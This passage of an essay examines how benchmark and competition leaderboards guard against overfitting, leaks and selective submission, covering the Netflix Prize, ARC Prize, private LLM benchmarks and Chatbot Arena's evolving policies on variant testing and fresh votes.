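The figures also show that the winners had adapted little to the quiz set. Cinematch's gap was 0.0011 before anyone had received a score, so the test set was apparently slightly harder. After almost three years of submissions, the winner's gap was only 0.0002 larger, although the team had improved on Cinematch by 0.096. That fits the close agreement between public and final scores in most large Kaggle contests.

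Netflix did not ask teams to name final entries, so any submission could win. This did little harm because the test set was large. It had about 1.4 million ratings if it contained half of those withheld. With that many ratings, luck would have caused only small differences between the scores of very similar entries.

Teams had ways around the submission limit, though. Netflix at first required a week between submissions, and *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* describes a later limit of one a day. At the end of 2007, BellKor was in first place and KorBell in second. In *Netflix*, nlathia (2007) assumed that the two teams were the same people, using a second name to get more submissions. If so, they may not have broken any rule, because Netflix allowed individuals to belong to several teams.

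### Running the code on unseen inputs

Netflix gave competitors the test inputs and withheld only the answers. In a code competition, the organisers also withhold the inputs, and the platform runs each competitor's submitted program on them. Competitors therefore cannot label the test items by hand, or choose training data that resemble them as the winners of the LANL contest did.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a contest in solving visual puzzles, requires entrants in 2026 to submit a Kaggle notebook, which runs without internet access. The program therefore cannot send the puzzles to its maker or use an outside model to solve them.

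Scores can leak information even when the inputs are hidden. A competitor can change a program's answer to the seventeenth item it receives, for example, and see whether the score rises. The organisers estimate that all four contests held up to 2024 together produced about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. For 2025, ARC Prize (2025) separated the tasks that gave feedback from those that decided the prizes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), there were 120 of each. The live leaderboard used the first set, and the organisers reported results on the second only once, after the contest had closed.

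Teams also had to publish their solutions before seeing their official final scores. Without that condition, a team could see its score and then decide whether the prize was worth revealing its method. In 2026, ARC Prize applied the condition to all three of its contests.

The second set of tasks removes the effect of adapting to the first, but 120 tasks is a small sample. If a program would solve a quarter of all such puzzles, its score on 120 of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so luck could easily reverse the order of two teams 3 points apart.

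Code can also behave differently on items it recognises. In a 2026 AIcrowd contest, programs had to analyse 50 public and 50 private neural networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner noticed that one entry used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the program was written to treat the public networks differently. The organisers replied that they ran every entry on both sets, which let them monitor how closely the results agreed.

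### Waiting until the answers exist

Competitors cannot extract answers that do not exist yet. On CrunchDAO, a platform for prediction contests, they submit models that forecast values not yet known. According to a reply in *How to make a submission?*, competitors must wait eight days for a first score, until the true values are known, and the leaderboard shows only results on data from after the submission.

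Scoring forecasts against later outcomes is the most secure of these designs against leaks. It also tests whether a model still works when conditions change, which a random split of old data cannot do. But it suits only tasks whose outcomes eventually become known, and one week's results may be a poor measure of a model's quality. It also doesn't prevent selective submission, since a competitor who enters many forecasts and is ranked by the best one can still win by luck.

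Tests of language models also need new data because developers train the models on much of the internet, which may include the test. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes tests built from each new half-year of scientific preprints. Software cuts the papers into fragments and turns them into questions, for instance by removing a passage and asking which of four candidates belongs there. A model trained before the papers appeared cannot have memorised them, but later models may have, so the researchers need to rebuild the test.

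New questions can change results considerably. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a study in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a widely used public test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems. Because GSM8K's answers are public, the drop mainly reflects memorisation or training on similar problems. Adapting to a hidden test's scores would probably have a smaller effect.

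### Scoring a language model only once

Testing a commercial language model usually means sending the questions to its maker's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the company can store every question, whereas a person who sits an exam forgets most of them. A hidden test run this way may therefore be fully secret only the first time it is used.

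The data company Scale designed its SEAL leaderboards to address this problem. By default, Scale (2024) ranks a model only if none of its developer's models has been given the same questions before. A company cannot try 27 variants and publish the best, because only the first can be ranked. It can still compare the variants on its own tests, but a variant that scores well there by luck gains no advantage on Scale's questions.

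The drawback is that the company's next model can't enter until Scale writes new questions. Scale planned to update the leaderboards several times a year, but scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. Scale also allowed exceptions for major launches, showing those models in grey with a warning.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because outsiders can't check questions that Scale never publishes. Truong and colleagues also warn that a company that both runs a benchmark and sells services to developers may have a conflict of interest. They recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it works.

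ARC Prize has a separate testing policy for commercial models, with some of the same aims. It scores one run at each setting instead of averaging several, which makes the score noisier but prevents anyone from choosing the best of several runs. It also tells developers that its tests are "Not a Development Tool", so they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. If a developer has an unreleased model tested, ARC Prize publishes the result no later than 30 days after the model's release. That deadline does not cover models that are never released, so some unfavourable results could stay private.

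ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and hidden tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, which should raise their scores on those tasks. If scores on the hidden tasks start to catch up, developers may have gained access to the hidden tasks too. But the gap would also narrow if models became better at all such puzzles.

Cruz and Aji propose combining these protections in an occasional exam for language models. Developers would submit a finished model, or commit to a fixed version of it, before anyone outside a small committee knew what kinds of task to expect. Before the test, the organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks, so that anyone could later check that nobody had changed them. They would then run every model with the same software and publish all the tasks afterwards. Some research contests already do part of this. SemEval,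 a series of contests in language processing, releases its test data only during the evaluation period, and TREC, a similar series for search engines, uses surprise topics.

In August 2026 the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, held a separate event for AI models with a similar design. The organisers released three new problems on each of two days, and each model had six hours to solve them without human help. Under the rules in IOAI (2026), an organisation could enter up to three models, at most one of them unavailable to the public, and each model could make 50 submissions per problem. Because the problems were new, models could not prepare for them in advance, but a model could still improve its result by adapting to its 50 scores on each problem, unless separate data decided the result.

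### What the critics asked of the Arena

Chatbot Arena already has new questions every day, and most of its difficulties come from choices that developers make between private testing and publication. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues made two main proposals about private testing:

- The Arena should permanently publish the score of every variant it tests, with no option to withdraw one.
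- It should set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time for each developer.

They wanted the limit to apply to each developer as a whole, because outsiders can't check whether two models on a company's servers belong to the same family. They also asked developers to disclose how many variants they tested before a launch.

Publishing every score would protect the ranking most. Readers could see whether a model was the best of 2 or of 27 and estimate how much luck had contributed. But companies would have to reveal results for unfinished models, and some might stop testing on the Arena. IOAI's event shows that such disclosure is possible. It ranked every registered model, including internal ones, though it planned to publish only a percentile for the internal ones.

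A developer could get around a limit of three variants at a time by testing 27 in nine rounds of three and picking the best. After 3,000 votes each, the best of three identical models gains about 5 points from luck, compared with 13 for the best of 27. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues ask for a limit per model launch, which would prevent this if the Arena could tell which tests belonged to which launch.

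LMArena accepted neither proposal. It argued that bias from selection disappears quickly as new users vote. Instead, it offered to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

How quickly the bias disappears depends on what happens to the old votes. Suppose the winner of 27 identical variants has 3,000 votes from private testing and a score 13 points too high. If the Arena adds the fresh votes to the old ones, the average error that remains after m fresh votes is

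13 × 3,000 / (3,000 + m)

The bias is still about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 3 after 10,000. If the Arena used only the fresh votes, the bias would disappear at once, but the score would be less precise, with a standard error of about 8 points after 2,000 votes. Waiting for 2,000 votes before removing the label therefore eliminates most of the luck only if the Arena stops counting the old votes.

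### How the Arena changed its policy

After the Llama 4 episode, the Arena also said in April 2025 that it was updating its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Three later versions of the policy show what changed: LMArena's of 8 September 2025, Arena's of 30 April 2026, and the latest, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Rule | September 2025 | April 2026 | Latest |
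|---|---|---|---|
| Score is preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer confirms in writing that a model listed before release is the one it will release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model must stay available for 30 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| No one can pause or stop a public model's test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer may choose a public model's standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
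| Developer may test several unreleased variants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer may withdraw an unreleased variant during its test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arena publishes the number of variants tested | No | No | No |

LMArena's preliminary label now covers more models than first proposed. It applies to any model whose votes came from before its release, even if the developer tested only one model. But the policy no longer gives a number of votes for removing the label. It requires only "enough", which could be more or fewer than 2,000, so readers can't tell how much of the early luck remains when the label disappears. Fresh votes are still the right remedy for luck, because they played no part in the developer's choice.

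The written confirmation deals with substitution, as in the Maverick case. It came with a new option that lets developers appear on the leaderboard shortly before a model's release if they publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, the Arena removes the score until it has tested the released version. This would have covered Meta's announcement fairly well, since anyone could download the released Maverick and compare it. A small difference would be much harder to detect in a model that runs only on its maker's servers, so the Arena depends more on the developer's word in such cases.

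The 30-day rule prevents a company from offering a model just long enough to win a high rank. It also gives the Arena time to collect fresh votes on the publicly available model.

The ban on stopping a public model's test removes another way to exploit luck. Ratings fluctuate as votes come in, especially early on, so a developer who could end the test at any time could wait for a high point or abandon the test after a bad start. Now the Arena finishes the test and publishes the score.

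None of this applies to unreleased variants. A developer can withdraw a variant whose early votes are poor and test another in its place, which makes it easier to try many. The Arena reserves only a fifth of its battles for pairs of public models, so unreleased models may take part in up to four-fifths of all battles.

The Arena's policy on how often models appear has moved closer to what the critics wanted. In September 2025 the Arena showed a model more often if its score was high or uncertain. Since April 2026 public models have typically had equal chances of appearing, with adjustments to protect the ranking and visitors' experience. This should reduce leading companies' data advantage, but makers of private variants still get extra questions from visitors.

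Standing instructions are a smaller loophole. Until at least April 2026, a developer could give its public model instructions that applied only in the Arena, such as to be friendlier or to format its answers in a certain way. The released model could therefore behave differently there than it did for customers. The latest policy no longer offers this option but does not forbid it.

Fresh votes cannot undo tuning to voters' taste, because new voters tend to like the same things as the old ones. If a developer released the chattiest of 27 variants and Arena visitors enjoy chatty answers, the model will keep its high score no matter how many more people vote. That score would be accurate for the model on the Arena, but readers would need to know how many variants the developer tested to judge how hard it had selected for these voters. The Arena's current policy does not require it to disclose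 that number.
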